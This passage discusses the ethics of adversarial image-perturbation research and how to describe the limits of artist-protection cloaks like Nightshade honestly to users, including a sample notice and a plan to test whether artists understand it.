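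A researcher should decline some work outright, such as making a perturbation that hides abuse images. Someone who wants to strengthen an abuse filter should work with its operator and an organisation legally allowed to hold such images. A request to harden a face recogniser calls for more judgment. A bank that wants to stop fraudsters from opening accounts in other people's names has a good reason to ask. If a police force wants to identify masked demonstrators, the researcher can refuse, or insist on legal limits first.

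### Telling users what a protection can't do

Technical results can mislead people who aren't used to them. LightShed's 99.98% detection rate for Nightshade images measures how well a company could find the treated pictures, and an artist can't tell from it how closely a model could imitate her. She can make better use of Hanna Foerster's plain statement, in the University of Cambridge's announcement, that artists using such tools "are still at risk" of having their work used without consent.

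Because protection varies so much between artists, a notice should count artists instead of giving an average, and describe a copier who keeps the best of several attempts. Suppose a team tests a cloak on 40 artists against five removal methods, and at least one method produces a convincing imitation of 14 of them. The notice could read:

> In October 2026 we tried five ways of removing this protection. We could still imitate 14 of 40 artists, and we can't predict whether you would be one of them. Newer removal methods may work better, and we can't update copies that people have already saved. We advise against posting this picture if you wouldn't post it unprotected.

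The notice's last sentence is for people who would otherwise post nothing, since they have the most to lose if the cloak fails. The notice should appear when the program saves a picture, because that is when the artist decides whether to post it. The team should also check that people understand it. It could show 100 artists the notice and another 100 the tool's usual description, then ask both groups how many of their next ten pictures they would post and how long they expect the protection to last. If the answers hardly differ, the team should rewrite the notice before releasing the tool.
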